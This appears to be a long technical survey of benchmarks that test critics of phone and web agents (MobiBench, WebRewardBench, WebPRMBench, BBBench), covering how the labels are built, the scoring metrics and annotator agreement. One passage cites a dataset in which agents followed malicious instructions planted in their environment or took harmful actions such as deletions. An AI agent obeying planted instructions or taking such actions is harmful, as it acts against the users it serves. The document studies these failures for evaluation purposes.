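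A check on one agent also doesn't show whether MobiBench would rank several agents in the right order. *OpenCUA* (2025) offers some evidence that this kind of labelling can. It introduces AgentNetBench, a set of 100 desktop tasks with several valid actions marked by hand at each step, and reports that agents' scores on it correlate strongly with their results on live benchmarks. Scores can correlate strongly and still all be too high, so the comparison with human judges is still needed.

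### What happened when a critic checked each action

Im and colleagues also tested self-reflection, in which a model critiques its own proposed action. If it judges the action incorrect, it explains why, and the agent tries again with that feedback. Self-reflection made all three GPT-4.1 models perform worse.

| Model | Tasks completed without the critic | Tasks completed with the critic |
|---|---|---|
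| GPT-4.1 | 42.72% | 38.19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.68% | 26.77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.74% | 2.17% |

For GPT-4.1, only 52.94% of the actions the critic flagged were wrong. The second attempt corrected 80 errors but turned 127 correct actions into wrong ones. This net loss of 47 correct actions across 4,173 steps lowered step accuracy from 81.06% to 79.93%. The extra model calls also raised the cost per task from about $0.16 to $0.23.

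The reported percentages imply that the critic flagged about 340 actions, of which 180 were wrong. Without the critic, GPT-4.1 makes about 790 errors on these screens, so the critic caught fewer than a quarter of them. Its verdicts were right on about 81.5% of steps, compared with 81.1% if it had approved every action, so it would look slightly useful if judged by accuracy alone.

The harm came from how the agent responded to rejections. When the critic flagged a wrong action, the agent found a valid replacement only 44% of the time. When it flagged a correct action, the agent switched to a wrong one about 79% of the time. At those rates, about 64% of the flagged actions would have to be wrong for the corrections to offset the new errors. That threshold might be lower with a more capable policy, which would more often choose a valid action after a false alarm.

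Task success fell by 4.5 points, although step accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Correcting a step makes a task succeed only if all the other steps are right, whereas a new error can cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

The prompt probably caused some of the false alarms because it included instructions to "be extremely strict" and to reject anything "even slightly misaligned". In *CUARewardBench*, a longer prompt similarly led models to mark successful runs as failures over minor imperfections.

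The recordings may have caused others. According to the prompt, the critic gets a screenshot taken after the action, but MobiBench has the next screen only for the default action. If the critic saw that screen after the agent had chosen a different valid action, the result would have looked wrong.

The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular critic and prompt than against critics in general. When Im and colleagues gave the agents only images of the screen, without the text description of its elements, self-reflection made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 26.97% to 26.77%, a difference of one task in 508. They suggest that a stronger critic or a more elaborate checking process might help.

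### What the labels leave out

MobiBench does not rank the valid actions, so a critic that always preferred the slower route could still get full marks. Some of the roughly 160 false alarms in the self-reflection experiment may have been reasonable objections to slow routes, but the labels don't distinguish these from objections to the best action on the screen.

The labels don't distinguish wrong actions from one another either. If a screen has 36 possible taps and three are valid, the labels allow 99 comparisons between a valid tap and a wrong one, but none between two wrong ones. Sun and colleagues' benchmark, BBBench, divides wrong actions into distractors and unrelated errors.

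Because the path is fixed, MobiBench also can't test whether an agent recovers from a mistake. An agent that opens the wrong menu fails the task immediately, whereas in a live run it could go back and still succeed. This may be why MobiBench gives lower scores than the judges on simple and moderate screens. Im and colleagues suggest adding recorded runs that contain occasional errors, and keeping a second default path where annotators' routes differ greatly in length.

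*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, deals with slower routes by joining several people's recordings of the same task into a graph. Each node is a screen and each link is an action someone took. The agent succeeds if it reaches the final node and declares the task finished, so an agent that chooses a longer route has to complete it. However, the graph contains only recorded routes, and Im and colleagues consider such graphs too much work to build for every new app.

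## WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench: ranking one preferred action against four rejected ones

WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench test critics directly, unlike MobiBench, which Im and colleagues built to score agents. The two critic tests make the critic compare candidates for the same decision. Each step consists of a task, a web page, the agent's history and five candidate actions. The preferred action comes from a successful run, and the four rejected ones are actions that AI models proposed for the same page. On the sweater page, Buy Now might be the preferred action, with the cart icon, Back, the size guide and Log out as the rejected ones. RewardBench 2, which tests reward models for text, uses a similar format, with one good answer among four.

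### Where the candidates come from

*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebRewardBench, which contains 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, whose demonstrations provide the preferred actions. The other 69 come from WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a shop, a forum and a code repository. WebArena has no demonstrations, so the team recorded its own.

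GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL proposed candidates for the rejected actions. Some of these would have worked, so Kim and colleagues used rules to filter them out. For example, the rules don't count clicking a search box as wrong when the demonstrator typed into it directly. The rule for scrolling is cruder: if the demonstrator scrolled, any other type of action counts as wrong, which could include clicking a visible link that leads to the right place. The team acknowledges that the rules can't guarantee correct labels, and also checked the rejected actions by hand.

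*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the format to 1,150 steps in WebPRMBench. Mind2Web again accounts for 707 steps and WebArena for 201. WorkArena, which covers office software, adds 212, and AssistantBench, which has open-ended tasks on real websites, adds 30. The team started from successful agent runs that people had already checked and kept those with the fewest steps. Annotators then removed any remaining detours. The preferred action is therefore meant to be the optimal one, whereas in WebRewardBench it is the action the demonstrator took.

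The rejected actions in WebPRMBench come from a wider pool of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team applied rules to remove any that might work, then reviewed the rest by hand and discarded doubtful cases. Only actions that are clearly invalid or make no progress should remain.

This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes suboptimal actions. Add to Cart shouldn't appear among the rejected actions on the sweater page, so the test can't check whether a critic ranks it above the cart icon. In one of Zhang and colleagues' case studies, an agent has to create a milestone on GitLab and can either open "Issues", which is the direct route, or take a detour through "Project information". Their critic picks the direct route, while Web-Shepherd, the critic by Kim and colleagues, picks the detour. If the filter works as intended, WebPRMBench contains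 no comparisons like this one.

### Five measures and their chance levels

Kim and colleagues use the first three measures in the table, and Zhang and colleagues use the last two.

| Measure | Definition | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1 divided by the preferred action's rank | 0.46 |
| Step accuracy | Share of steps where the preferred action gets the highest score | 20% |
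| Trajectory accuracy | Share of tasks where the preferred action gets the highest score at every step | 0.03% for a five-step task |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs where the critic prefers the preferred action to a rejected one | 50% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | Share of steps where the preferred action beats all four rejected ones | 20%, or 6.25% with separate verdicts |

A critic that orders five candidates at random puts the preferred action in each position equally often, so its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46. A score of 0.5 is therefore only slightly better than chance.

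Barring ties, best-of-N accuracy is the same as step accuracy for a critic that scores each candidate. A pairwise critic gives four separate verdicts, one for each rejected action, and random guessing would get all four right in 1 of 16 steps, or 6.25%. Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to judge pairs, has a best-of-N accuracy of 15.4% on the WebArena part of WebPRMBench. That is below the 20% expected from randomly scoring the five candidates, but well above the 6.25% expected from random pairwise verdicts.

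A critic with high pairwise accuracy can still choose wrongly on many steps. If it gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, its best-of-N accuracy, the share of steps on which it gets all four pairs right, is 0.9^4, or about 66%. In 100 steps, the critic makes 40 errors across 400 pairs. Best-of-N accuracy is 60% if each error falls on a different step and 90% if they all fall on the same ten steps.

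When errors cluster in the same steps, two critics can rank differently on pairwise and best-of-N accuracy. On WebPRMBench, GPT-4o-mini has slightly higher pairwise accuracy than GPT-5 (82.6% against 82.1%) but much lower best-of-N accuracy (56.9% against 65.5%). When GPT-5 fails a step, it ranks about 2.1 of the four rejected actions above the preferred one, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's errors therefore affect fewer steps, which makes it the better choice for best-of-N selection. Some of its clustered errors may also be reasonable disagreements with the label, since one badly chosen preferred action can produce four errors.

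### How Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter score

Web-Shepherd is a pointwise critic. It first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then estimates how far each candidate action gets the agent through the list. A subgoal's score is the probability that it is complete plus half the probability that it is in progress, and the action's score is the average across subgoals. A subgoal that is 60% likely to be complete and 20% likely to be in progress scores 0.7.

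The table shows some of the WebRewardBench results for text-only input. The Mind2Web columns cover the benchmark's largest part, which has 417 steps. The benchmark supplies the reference checklists.

| Critic | Checklist | Mind2Web steps | Mind2Web tasks | WebArena steps | WebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 11.8% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reference | 40.8% | 12.4% | 39.1% | 15% |
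| GPT-4o | None | 33.6% | 3.3% | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 51.3% | 11.6% | 53.6% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | Its own | 76.7% | 43.8% | 94.2% | 80% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | Reference | 85.9% | 61.2% | 95.7% | 85% |

Kim and colleagues' headline comparison on WebArena tasks is 85% for Web-Shepherd with the reference checklist against 5% for GPT-4o-mini with no checklist. With the same checklist, GPT-4o-mini reaches 15%. Web-Shepherd still leads by a wide margin, but the percentages imply that there are only 20 WebArena tasks, so the comparison is 17 tasks against three.

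Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini's step accuracy is far below the 20% expected by chance. One likely reason is that it supplied some of the rejected actions, so it has to reject its own mistakes. Ties may be another reason. The prompted models rate each action from 1 to 5, and when several actions tie for the highest rating, the model hasn't singled out the preferred one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the five ratings with three labels, GPT-4o's step accuracy on WebArena fell from 37.7% to 20.3%.

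WebArbiter is a pairwise critic that also reads the policy's stated reason for each candidate and writes its own criteria for the task before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained it in two stages on about 30,000 pairs. It first learned to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o3, then received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

The 7B version of WebArbiter has an average best-of-N accuracy of 74.6% on WebPRMBench, 9.1 points above GPT-5. A version built on the newer Qwen3-8B reaches 76.7%. Most of the 7B version's lead over GPT-5 comes from Mind2Web, where it scores 89.5% and GPT-5 scores 62.4%. WebArbiter's training pairs come from Mind2Web too. On the other three environments, the percentages work out to about 308 correct steps out of 443 for WebArbiter and 300 for GPT-5, a difference small enough to be chance.

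The policy's stated reasons can also mislead a critic. In one GitLab task, the agent had to set a user's status. One candidate's reason described clicking "Set status", but its action pointed to the wrong element. WebArbiter had listed correct element references among its criteria, yet it preferred this candidate because the reason fitted the task so well.

The 8B version of Web-Shepherd gets 95.7% of WebArena steps right in WebRewardBench but only 43.9% in WebPRMBench. The reference checklist can't explain much of the gap, since Web-Shepherd scored 94.2% on WebRewardBench with its own checklist. WebPRMBench has more WebArena steps and takes its rejected actions from more models, and either difference could make it harder. A score on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict the score on the other, even for the same group of websites. On WorkArena, the 3B version has a pairwise accuracy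 of exactly 50% and a best-of-N accuracy of 21.2%, about what random ordering would give.

Both critics also improved live agents that chose among five sampled actions. On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, Web-Shepherd raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.6% to 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini with WebArbiter averaged 40.5% across the five sites.

### Results from September 2026

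*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer critics on WebPRMBench but leaves out Mind2Web because it overlaps with the training data. The paper averages the scores from the three remaining environments equally, so one AssistantBench step counts as much as seven WorkArena steps. Converting the percentages back into step counts, so that every step counts equally, changes the ranking of the critics.

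| Critic | Average best-of-N accuracy | Steps right out of 443 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.7% | 296 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on Peng and colleagues' pairs | 68.3% | 293 |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 302 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.5% | 287 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on WebArbiter pairs | 64.6% | 270 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 64.0% | 278 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest average because it gets 22 of the 30 AssistantBench steps right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets the most steps right overall. With 443 steps, chance could easily move a total by ten, so the test can't separate the top four. The choice between average and total also affects whether training seems to help, since training Qwen3.5-9B on WebArbiter's pairs raises its average by 0.6 points but lowers its total by eight steps.

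Peng and colleagues argue that many of WebArbiter's training pairs are too easy. Only 24% of them compare two actions of the same type on elements that exist on the page. In the rest, a critic may be able to spot the wrong action without understanding the task, for instance because the action names a missing button. Their method combines recorded runs into a graph of page elements and uses it to find plausible mistakes. One rule picks another element on the same page with similar text, such as the link to the 1984 film of *Dune* when the user wants the 2021 one. Another picks an action that will be right later, such as pressing search before typing anything. About 75% of the resulting pairs compare the same type of action on real elements. Training on them adds 15 steps to Qwen3.5-9B's total and about 31 to 69 steps to the totals of the five smaller Qwen models they also trained.

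*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, also from September 2026, gives the critic more information about each candidate action by using a world model to predict the page that would follow. In training, the world model describes the page it expects. A second language model sees only this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting point. The world model receives a reward if the second model picks the right page, so it learns to describe how the outcomes differ.

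With the same preference pairs for training, adding these descriptions raised the average best-of-N accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-7B from 55.8% to 72.7%. Descriptions from WebWorld-8B, an existing world model that writes out the whole predicted page, raised it to 67.6%. The new world model was trained on WebArena pages, so WorkArena is a better test of how well it works on unfamiliar sites. There, its descriptions raised best-of-N accuracy from 52.9% to 62.3%, slightly below the 64.3% reached with WebWorld-8B's.

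The gain also appeared in live tasks on WebArena-Lite. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of them when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it chose among five of its own proposals, and 28.5% when it was also given the predicted outcomes.

### Reordering the rejected actions

None of these measures depends on how a critic orders the four rejected actions. Suppose two critics rank the candidates on the sweater page as follows.

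| Critic | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Buy Now | Cart icon | Size guide | Back | Log out |
| D | Buy Now | Log out | Back | Size guide | Cart icon |

Both get full marks on every measure. The order of the rejected actions also has no effect on the scores when the preferred action isn't first. If the preferred action is in position r, its reciprocal rank is 1/r, the critic gets 5 − r of the four pairs right, and the step counts as correct only if r is 1. Five candidates can appear in 120 different orders, but these measures have only five possible results, each shared by 24 orders. Measures that use grades, such as those in BBBench, can give different scores to some of these orders.

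Pairwise testing has the same gap. Five candidates form ten pairs, but WebPRMBench uses only the four that include the preferred action, so the critic never has to compare two rejected actions.

A live agent needs those comparisons whenever its samples don't include the best action. Zhang and colleagues select among five sampled actions with a knockout tournament, in which the critic compares two candidates at a time and the winner advances. If Buy Now isn't among the five, every match is between actions that the test would have counted as equally wrong. Critic C would choose to open the cart, and critic D would choose to log the user out.

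### When a second action is also good

MobiBench's annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per phone screen. Web pages often have several valid actions too, but WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench have only one preferred action per step. If the filter catches a second good action, it is removed from the test, and the critic never has to recognise it. If the filter misses it, it becomes a rejected action, and a critic that prefers it loses marks.

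Peng and colleagues checked 100 of WebArbiter's training pairs by hand and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives. In their own training data, the figure was 12 out of 100. The WebPRMBench test steps had an extra round of human review, so their error rate is probably lower. But even a few mistakes would matter, because each step has four rejected actions, and a good critic can fail the step if any one of them is actually valid.

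If 5% of rejected actions, spread at random, were as good as the preferred one, about 19% of steps would contain at least one such action. A perfect critic that chose at random between equally good actions would then have a best-of-N accuracy of about 90%. If the share were instead 30%, the error rate from the training pairs, its accuracy would be about 55%, lower than GPT-5's actual score.

Cleaner filtering would raise this ceiling, but it would also make the test less like the choices a live agent faces. A capable policy may sample Buy Now, Add to Cart and a saved one-click order among its five actions, and all three could lead to the purchase. WebPRMBench keeps one workable action per step and replaces the others with clear mistakes, so it can't show whether a critic would choose the quickest of the three.

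## BBBench: grading every action on a screen

Sun and colleagues introduced BBBench in *Beyond Binary* in May 2026. For each phone screen, it lists nearly every action an agent could take next and assigns each action one of the four grades, from optimal to unrelated error. Slow but workable actions, which WebPRMBench filters out, have their own grade.

### Where the candidates come from

Sun and colleagues started with 591 MobiBench screens and their valid actions. The screens come from 102 tasks in more than 50 Android apps, including Gmail, Maps, DoorDash and Duolingo.

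They then added every interactive element on each screen as a candidate, combining Android's description of the screen's layout with the output of OmniParser V2, a program that finds buttons, links and input fields in screenshots. They also had a vision-language model propose actions and collected its plausible mistakes, because a list of every button doesn't show which wrong ones an agent might mistake for the right one.

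BBBench has 18,192 candidate actions, or about 31 per screen, compared with five per step in WebPRMBench. Taps make up 73% and scrolls 13%. Typing, opening an app, going back and ending the task each make up 3% to 4%. That is about four scrolls and one of each of the last four actions per screen, so most screens probably have the same eight standard commands.

Some of these commands are very easy to reject, such as two on one screen that type an empty string and open an app without naming one. A policy that samples eight actions would rarely propose either. The pool therefore mixes realistic errors with unrealistic ones, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many candidates came from the model's mistakes.

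### Two questions, four grades

Annotators grade a candidate action by answering two yes-or-no questions. They first ask, "Does executing this action positively advance the user's task toward completion?" If the answer is yes, they ask whether the action follows the most efficient path. An action on that path is optimal, and one that adds unnecessary steps is suboptimal.

If the action doesn't advance the task, the annotators ask whether it is related to the instruction. The cart icon is a distractor because it belongs to the same functional category as buying. An action with no logical connection to the instruction is an unrelated error.

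| Grade | Level | Candidates | Share | Average per screen | YouTube example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 3 | 1,612 | 8.9% | 2.7 | 2 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 652 | 3.6% | 1.1 | 6 |
| Distractor | 1 | 2,871 | 15.8% | 4.9 | 4 |
| Unrelated error | 0 | 13,057 | 71.8% | 22.1 | 24 |
| All | – | 18,192 | 100% | 30.8 | 36 |

The optimal and suboptimal grades together cover 3.8 actions per screen, about 30% more than MobiBench's average. The annotators may have accepted some slow routes that MobiBench left out, or the 102 tasks may offer more alternatives than usual. Near-duplicates probably account for part of the difference.

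The last column of the table shows a YouTube screen that Sun and colleagues use as an example. The user has asked the agent to open YouTube, search for OpenAI and subscribe. The agent is already on OpenAI's channel page, so it only has to tap Subscribe and declare the task finished.

The two optimal candidates are the Subscribe button and a point at its edge. The six suboptimal ones include the channel menu and OpenAI's avatar. The distractors include the left and right ends of the search bar and the icon that clears the search. The 24 unrelated errors include Home, Back and irrelevant videos.

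Both optimal candidates are the same Subscribe button, and two of the four distractors are the same search bar. A critic that recognises the button will probably score both candidates highly, so the screen tests fewer than 36 separate judgements.

### How the annotators settled disagreements

The annotators all had at least three months' experience of labelling how people and agents navigate apps. Before starting, they worked through 50 calibration examples covering all four grades. Three annotators then graded each candidate independently, which comes to about 54,600 judgements.

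At least two of the three had to agree on a grade. For ambiguous candidates, the team carried out the action in a phone emulator and checked whether the task had moved forward. A senior annotator reviewed every disagreement and made the final decision using this evidence.

The published procedure is unclear about two-to-one votes. In one part, the majority decides the grade, while in another, every candidate without a unanimous grade goes to the emulator. Under the first rule, two annotators who guessed wrongly about an unfamiliar icon could outvote one who knew what it did.

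The emulator is most useful for factual disputes. For example, annotators might disagree about the channel menu because they don't know whether it contains a Subscribe option, and they could open it to find out. But if all three made the same wrong assumption, they would agree on the grade and nobody would check.

Running the action also requires recreating the screen. Im and colleagues built MobiBench from saved screenshots partly because adverts, cached data and app updates make it hard to reproduce the same state in a live app. Running an action can also have real consequences. A disputed tap in DoorDash, for example, could order a meal. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with either problem in their account of the annotation.

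### What counts as progress

Sun and colleagues argue that suboptimal actions can be told apart from distractors by running the action and observing the result. The emulator can show that a tap opened the channel menu, but someone still has to decide whether that was progress, because the Subscribe button was already on the screen.

According to the guidelines, an action makes progress if it brings the agent measurably closer to the goal. But no action could be suboptimal if closeness were measured in the obvious way, by the smallest number of steps still needed.

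Suppose the shortest route to the goal takes five steps. One action can't leave fewer than four steps, because then the shortest route would have taken fewer than five. An action that brings the agent closer must therefore leave exactly four steps, so it is on a shortest route and is optimal. Any other action leaves at least five steps and makes no progress.

On the YouTube screen, the agent is one tap away from subscribing. If it opens the channel menu, it needs one more tap, or two if it has to close the menu first. If it types an empty string and nothing changes, it still needs one. Counting the remaining steps would therefore rank typing the empty string, an unrelated error, as equal to or better than opening the menu, a suboptimal action.

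The annotators must have used a looser idea of progress, perhaps counting any action that started a route that could reach the goal. That fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that the suboptimal actions on this screen eventually lead to a subscription. However, the search bar is a distractor, even though searching for OpenAI again would also lead back to the channel.

An action could instead count as progress only if it completes part of the task. Tapping Add to Cart would qualify because the sweater stays in the cart, but opening the channel menu wouldn't. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give different grades, and the screen after the tap doesn't show which one to use.

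The value of an action may also depend on what comes after it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* argues this for runs that an agent has already finished. Its critic uses later steps to judge what each action contributed, and gives the action one of six labels, including useful but inefficient, exploratory, redundant and harmful. Many BBBench candidates have no later steps, because no agent carried them out as part of a run.

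BBBench has no grade for sensible exploration. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well critics judge the steps of tool-using agents, labels a step neutral if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. A BBBench annotator has to decide whether the action advances the task. If an agent scrolls through a settings page looking for an option that turns out to be elsewhere, the scroll would probably count as a distractor, even though it was reasonable.

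### How far annotators agree

In describing the annotation, Sun and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed or how many candidates went to the emulator. MobiBench's 93% agreement can't substitute for the missing agreement rate, because its judges assessed whole runs rather than individual actions.

Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for agreement between two annotators. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the annotators always agree. With BBBench's mix of grades, two annotators who assigned grades at random in the same proportions would agree on about 55% of candidates.

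Kappa could be high even if the suboptimal grade were unreliable. Suppose two annotators each call 652 candidates suboptimal, with no overlap, and agree on all the others. They would still agree on 93% of candidates, with a kappa of 0.84. To show that the suboptimal grade is reliable, Sun and colleagues would need to report agreement on that grade separately.

Results from other datasets suggest that agreement depends heavily on what annotators have to judge. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators sorted computer agents' actions into aligned actions and three kinds of misaligned ones. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two annotators. But an inefficient action still counted as aligned, so the annotators didn't have to judge efficiency.

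The two annotators in *AgentProcessBench* labelled each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, with a kappa of 0.767. They could consult official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. But their final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so they weren't simply copying the models.

Annotators agreed less in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). Their kappa was 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the goal, but between 0.36 and 0.45 on how it had gone about the task.

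*RideWay* (2026), a test of agents that book taxis, comes closest to BBBench's question about the most efficient path. Two annotators compared pairs of completed runs and decided which was more efficient, with ties allowed. They agreed on 18 of 23 pairs (kappa 0.658). The sample is small, and their task was easier than BBBench's because they could see both runs in full. A BBBench annotator has to imagine the rest of each route from a single screen, and carrying out one action in an emulator reveals only the next step.

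Kappa also depends on the mix of labels, so we can't predict BBBench's kappa from these figures. But the figures suggest that BBBench's annotators would find it harder to agree on progress and efficiency than on whether an action is related to the task.

### About one suboptimal action per screen

The 652 suboptimal actions average 1.1 per screen, but they are spread unevenly, since the YouTube screen has six. If every screen with suboptimal actions had six, only 109 of the 591 screens would have any, and the rest couldn't test whether a critic ranks suboptimal actions above distractors. Sun and colleagues report only the total, so the number of screens that can test this is unknown.

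They say the shortage exists because most phone screens have few redundant routes that still work, and because identifying these routes reliably takes a lot of human checking.

Suboptimal actions are probably much more common among the actions a policy proposes than among BBBench's candidates. They make up only 3.6% of the candidates, partly because the pool includes every irrelevant button. A policy that interprets the instruction correctly will avoid most of those buttons and may often choose a slow but workable route.

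MobiBench's paths also limit which screens BBBench can include. Those paths tend to be direct and don't include recovery from mistakes, so BBBench has few, if any, screens from the middle of a detour or just after an error.

The right action can be very different on those screens. It may be to tap the cart icon once the sweater is in the cart, or Back after the agent has opened the wrong menu. Back is usually wrong on a direct route, so a critic that always scored it low would probably lose little on BBBench. In live use, that critic could leave an agent stuck in the wrong menu.

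### Why distractors rank above unrelated errors

Search engine researchers have long used similar grades. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes a test in which assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). A passage that seemed related to the query but didn't answer it received a 1. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers counted grades of 2 and 3 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

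BBBench's lower two grades, distractor and unrelated error, also differ only in how related the action is to the request. Neither advances the task, and a distractor may set the agent back further. On the YouTube screen, tapping the search bar may cover the Subscribe button and force the agent to go back, while typing an empty string may do nothing. Under BBBench's grading, a critic should still score the search bar higher.

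This order has some diagnostic value, because a critic that ranks the search bar above an unrelated video has at least connected the screen to the instruction. But best-of-N selection executes only the top-ranked action, and a related mistake isn't necessarily a better action than an unrelated one.

About 88% of BBBench's candidates fall into these two grades. The emulator can't help separate them, because an action's effect on the screen doesn't show whether it is related to the instruction. The descriptions of a distractor also vary. The guidelines refer to elements in the same functional category as the instruction, while the YouTube example refers to visually similar buttons. Annotators who followed different descriptions could grade the same button differently.

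### No grade for harm

BBBench's grades don't record whether an action does damage or whether the user can undo it. In the earlier example of renaming an audio recording, an annotator could reasonably call tapping the delete button a distractor, since renaming and deleting are both ways of managing a file. Typing an empty string, which does nothing, would be an unrelated error. A critic would then get credit for ranking the deletion above the harmless action.

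*AgentProcessBench* gives its lowest label to steps that are incorrect or harmful, so some harmless mistakes get the same label as destructive ones. Ning and colleagues separate the two. Of their 1,000 misaligned actions, 210 caused unintended harm, 228 were merely irrelevant to the task, and 562 followed malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment.

*WebGuard* (2025) grades actions by risk instead of progress. People assigned actions on 193 websites one of three risk levels based on their possible consequences. An action is safe if its effects are trivial and the user can undo them immediately. For example, typing a review without submitting it is safe.

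Three levels leave out much about an action's consequences. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) classifies the consequences of actions in phone apps along several dimensions, including how easily the user can reverse them, whether they have long-term effects and whether they affect other people. It also covers the effect of repeating an action. For example, tapping Send twice may send two messages, while tapping a switch twice returns it to its original setting.

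An action can be both optimal and risky, so adding a fifth grade for harmful actions, below unrelated errors, wouldn't solve the problem. Buy Now, for example, is the quickest way to buy the sweater, but it also spends the user's money. Researchers could instead keep BBBench's grades for progress and add a separate risk label to each candidate. They could then check whether a critic that ranks Buy Now first also scores the delete button low enough for a veto to block it.

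## BBBench: scoring critics against the grades

Sun and colleagues use two measures to score a critic against BBBench's grades. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) rates the critic's ranking of all the candidates on a screen. Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of pairs from neighbouring grades that the critic orders correctly. The two scores can differ sharply, because a critic can have an almost perfect NDCG even if it ranks every suboptimal action below every distractor.

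### How the two measures work

NDCG gives each candidate a gain of 2^level − 1, which is 7 for an optimal action, 3 for a suboptimal one, 1 for a distractor and 0 for an unrelated error. The researcher sorts the candidates by the critic's score and divides each gain by log2(position + 1), so an optimal action contributes 7 in first place, 4.42 in second and 1.4 in 31st. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Sun and colleagues calculate NDCG for the top 8 candidates, the top 16 and the whole list.

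With these gains, NDCG depends heavily on which action is ranked first and very little on whether suboptimal actions rank above distractors. An average BBBench screen has, in round numbers, three optimal actions, one suboptimal action, five distractors and 22 unrelated errors. On a screen with these counts, a critic that puts one unrelated error first and orders everything else perfectly gets a whole-list NDCG of 0.76. A critic whose only mistake is to rank the suboptimal action below all five distractors gets 0.99.

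Pairwise preference accuracy measures that boundary directly. On each screen, Sun and colleagues compare every optimal action with every suboptimal one, every suboptimal action with every distractor, and every distractor with every unrelated error. Each critic gets a separate percentage for each of these three boundaries.

This measure skips pairs that are two or three grades apart, so it never tests whether a critic scores an optimal action above a distractor. It also averages over pairs, which gives some screens much more weight than others. The YouTube screen described earlier has six suboptimal actions and four distractors, so it supplies 24 pairs for the middle boundary, while the typical screen supplies five.

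### Eleven candidates on the Subscribe screen

Sun and colleagues publish scores from three critics for 11 of the 36 candidates on the YouTube screen, where the agent should tap Subscribe. They trained one of the critics, BBCritic, themselves. GAIA is a binary critic, a 7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained to answer "correct" or "wrong" for a proposed action. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that Sun and colleagues prompted for a score.

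| Candidate | Grade | BBCritic | GAIA | GAIA's verdict | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe button | Optimal | 8.56 | −4.66 | Correct | 2.90 |
| Subscribe button (edge) | Optimal | 8.50 | −4.62 | Correct | 2.90 |
| Channel menu | Suboptimal | 7.66 | −5.09 | Wrong | 0.80 |
| OpenAI avatar | Suboptimal | 7.47 | −5.09 | Wrong | 0.30 |
| Clear-search icon | Distractor | 7.38 | −3.98 | Wrong | 0.35 |
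| Search bar (right) | Distractor | 7.12 | −3.92 | Wrong | 0.20 |
| Search bar (left) | Distractor | 6.81 | −4.16 | Wrong | 0.40 |
| Home | Unrelated error | 6.78 | −4.56 | Wrong | −0.90 |
| Back | Unrelated error | 5.91 | −4.56 | Wrong | 0.20 |
| Open an unnamed app | Unrelated error | 5.31 | −3.81 | Wrong | −0.80 |
| Type an empty string | Unrelated error | 5.28 | −4.84 | Wrong | 0.30 |

BBCritic puts all 11 in the right order, so its NDCG is 1 and it gets 100% on each boundary. Some of the gaps are small. The avatar scores 0.09 higher than the clear-search icon, and the left end of the search bar scores 0.03 higher than Home.

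GAIA's scores produce a very different order.

| Position | Candidate | Gain | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open an unnamed app | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Search bar (right) | 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Clear-search icon | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Search bar (left) | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 6 | Home and Back (tied) | 0 | 2.58 and 2.81 | 0 |
| 7 | Subscribe button (edge) | 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
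| 8 | Subscribe button | 7 | 3.17 | 2.21 |
| 9 | Type an empty string | 0 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 10 and 11 | Channel menu and avatar (tied) | 3 each | 3.46 and 3.58 | 0.87 and 0.84 |

The contributions add up to about 7.8. The best possible order would give about 15.3, so GAIA's NDCG is 0.51. That is below the 0.66 average for a random order of these 11 candidates. The worst possible order would score 0.45.

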